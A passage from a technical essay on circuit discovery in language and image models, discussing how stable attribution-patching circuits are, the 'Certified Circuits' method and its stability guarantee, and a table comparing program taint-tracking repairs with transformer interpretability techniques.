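Changing the method's settings could have a larger effect. For the task about years in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one choice of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave 10, with only three edges in common. Yet the two circuits were almost equally accurate, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. The lowest overlap in the study, 0.071, is less informative because it came from circuits of six and nine edges that shared one edge, and neither reproduced the model's answers on more than a third of the prompts.

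Better estimates would remove only part of this instability, because an edge's true effect also varies from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues also patched every edge in GPT-2 Small exactly, and the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect. For attribution patching's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Even with exact effects, no single list of important edges fits every prompt equally well.

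Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against some of this variation. Their method works with any procedure for finding circuits:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability $p$ and find a circuit using those that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
3. Include a component if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the circuits, and exclude it if it is absent from more than a share $\tau$.
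4. Abstain on the rest, which also leaves them out of the final circuit.

With 99.9% confidence, each decision to include or exclude a component would stay the same after up to $r$ changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one prompt and

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the settings for the main image experiments, the formula gives 1.17 before rounding, so the guarantee covers one change. Raising $p$ to 0.99 extends it to 59 changes, but each run then uses only about 1% of the data. Anani and colleagues reuse stored passes, which keeps the total time to about 2.4 times that of finding one circuit.

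This method scales much better than proofs over a range of inputs. Anani and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and to large image models, including a vision transformer. In GPT-2 Small, the EAP-IG circuit needed 30% of the edges to reach full accuracy on indirect object identification, while the certified circuit needed 12.9%. On the task about years, they needed 4% and 1%. These are the best results after tuning $p$ and $\tau$ separately for each task, so the gains might be smaller with settings fixed in advance.

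The image results need more caution because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of the class it was built to recognise. On a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits got 94% right, compared with 7% for the full ResNet-101 network. But a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on this test. Removing the components for other classes may have biased the circuits towards their own class.

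Even with perfect accuracy scores, stability wouldn't imply that a circuit is correct. A procedure that returned the same 100 edges for every set of prompts would be perfectly stable. If a head is saturated on every prompt, attribution patching will miss it every time, and Certified Circuits can certify a circuit without it. Certified Circuits also leaves a component out when the evidence is mixed, whereas a sound taint rule keeps a label when it can't rule out an influence. This protects against components that appear by chance, but it can increase the number of misses.

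### Verdicts

| Taint repair | Transformer counterpart | Does it transfer? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules for single operations | Recomputing the softmax | Yes, for that operation | It is cheap and exact there, but later layers still cause errors |
| Rules learned by running the instruction | GUIDED-AP | Partly | An instruction's meaning is fixed, but a learned correction holds for one prompt or task |
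| Propagation through selected branches | Flagging and correcting suspect components | Partly | A separate reliability score costs more than patching the component |
| Changing the program's input | Activation patching | Only the testing of groups | Testing components one by one is the cost to be avoided |
| Separate marks for separate bits | A score for every path | Only in coarse form | The number of paths grows exponentially with depth |
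| Labelling when in doubt | Proven bounds and provable circuits | Not yet | Proofs have reached networks of 8 to 72 components, and certified circuits guarantee stability, not correctness |
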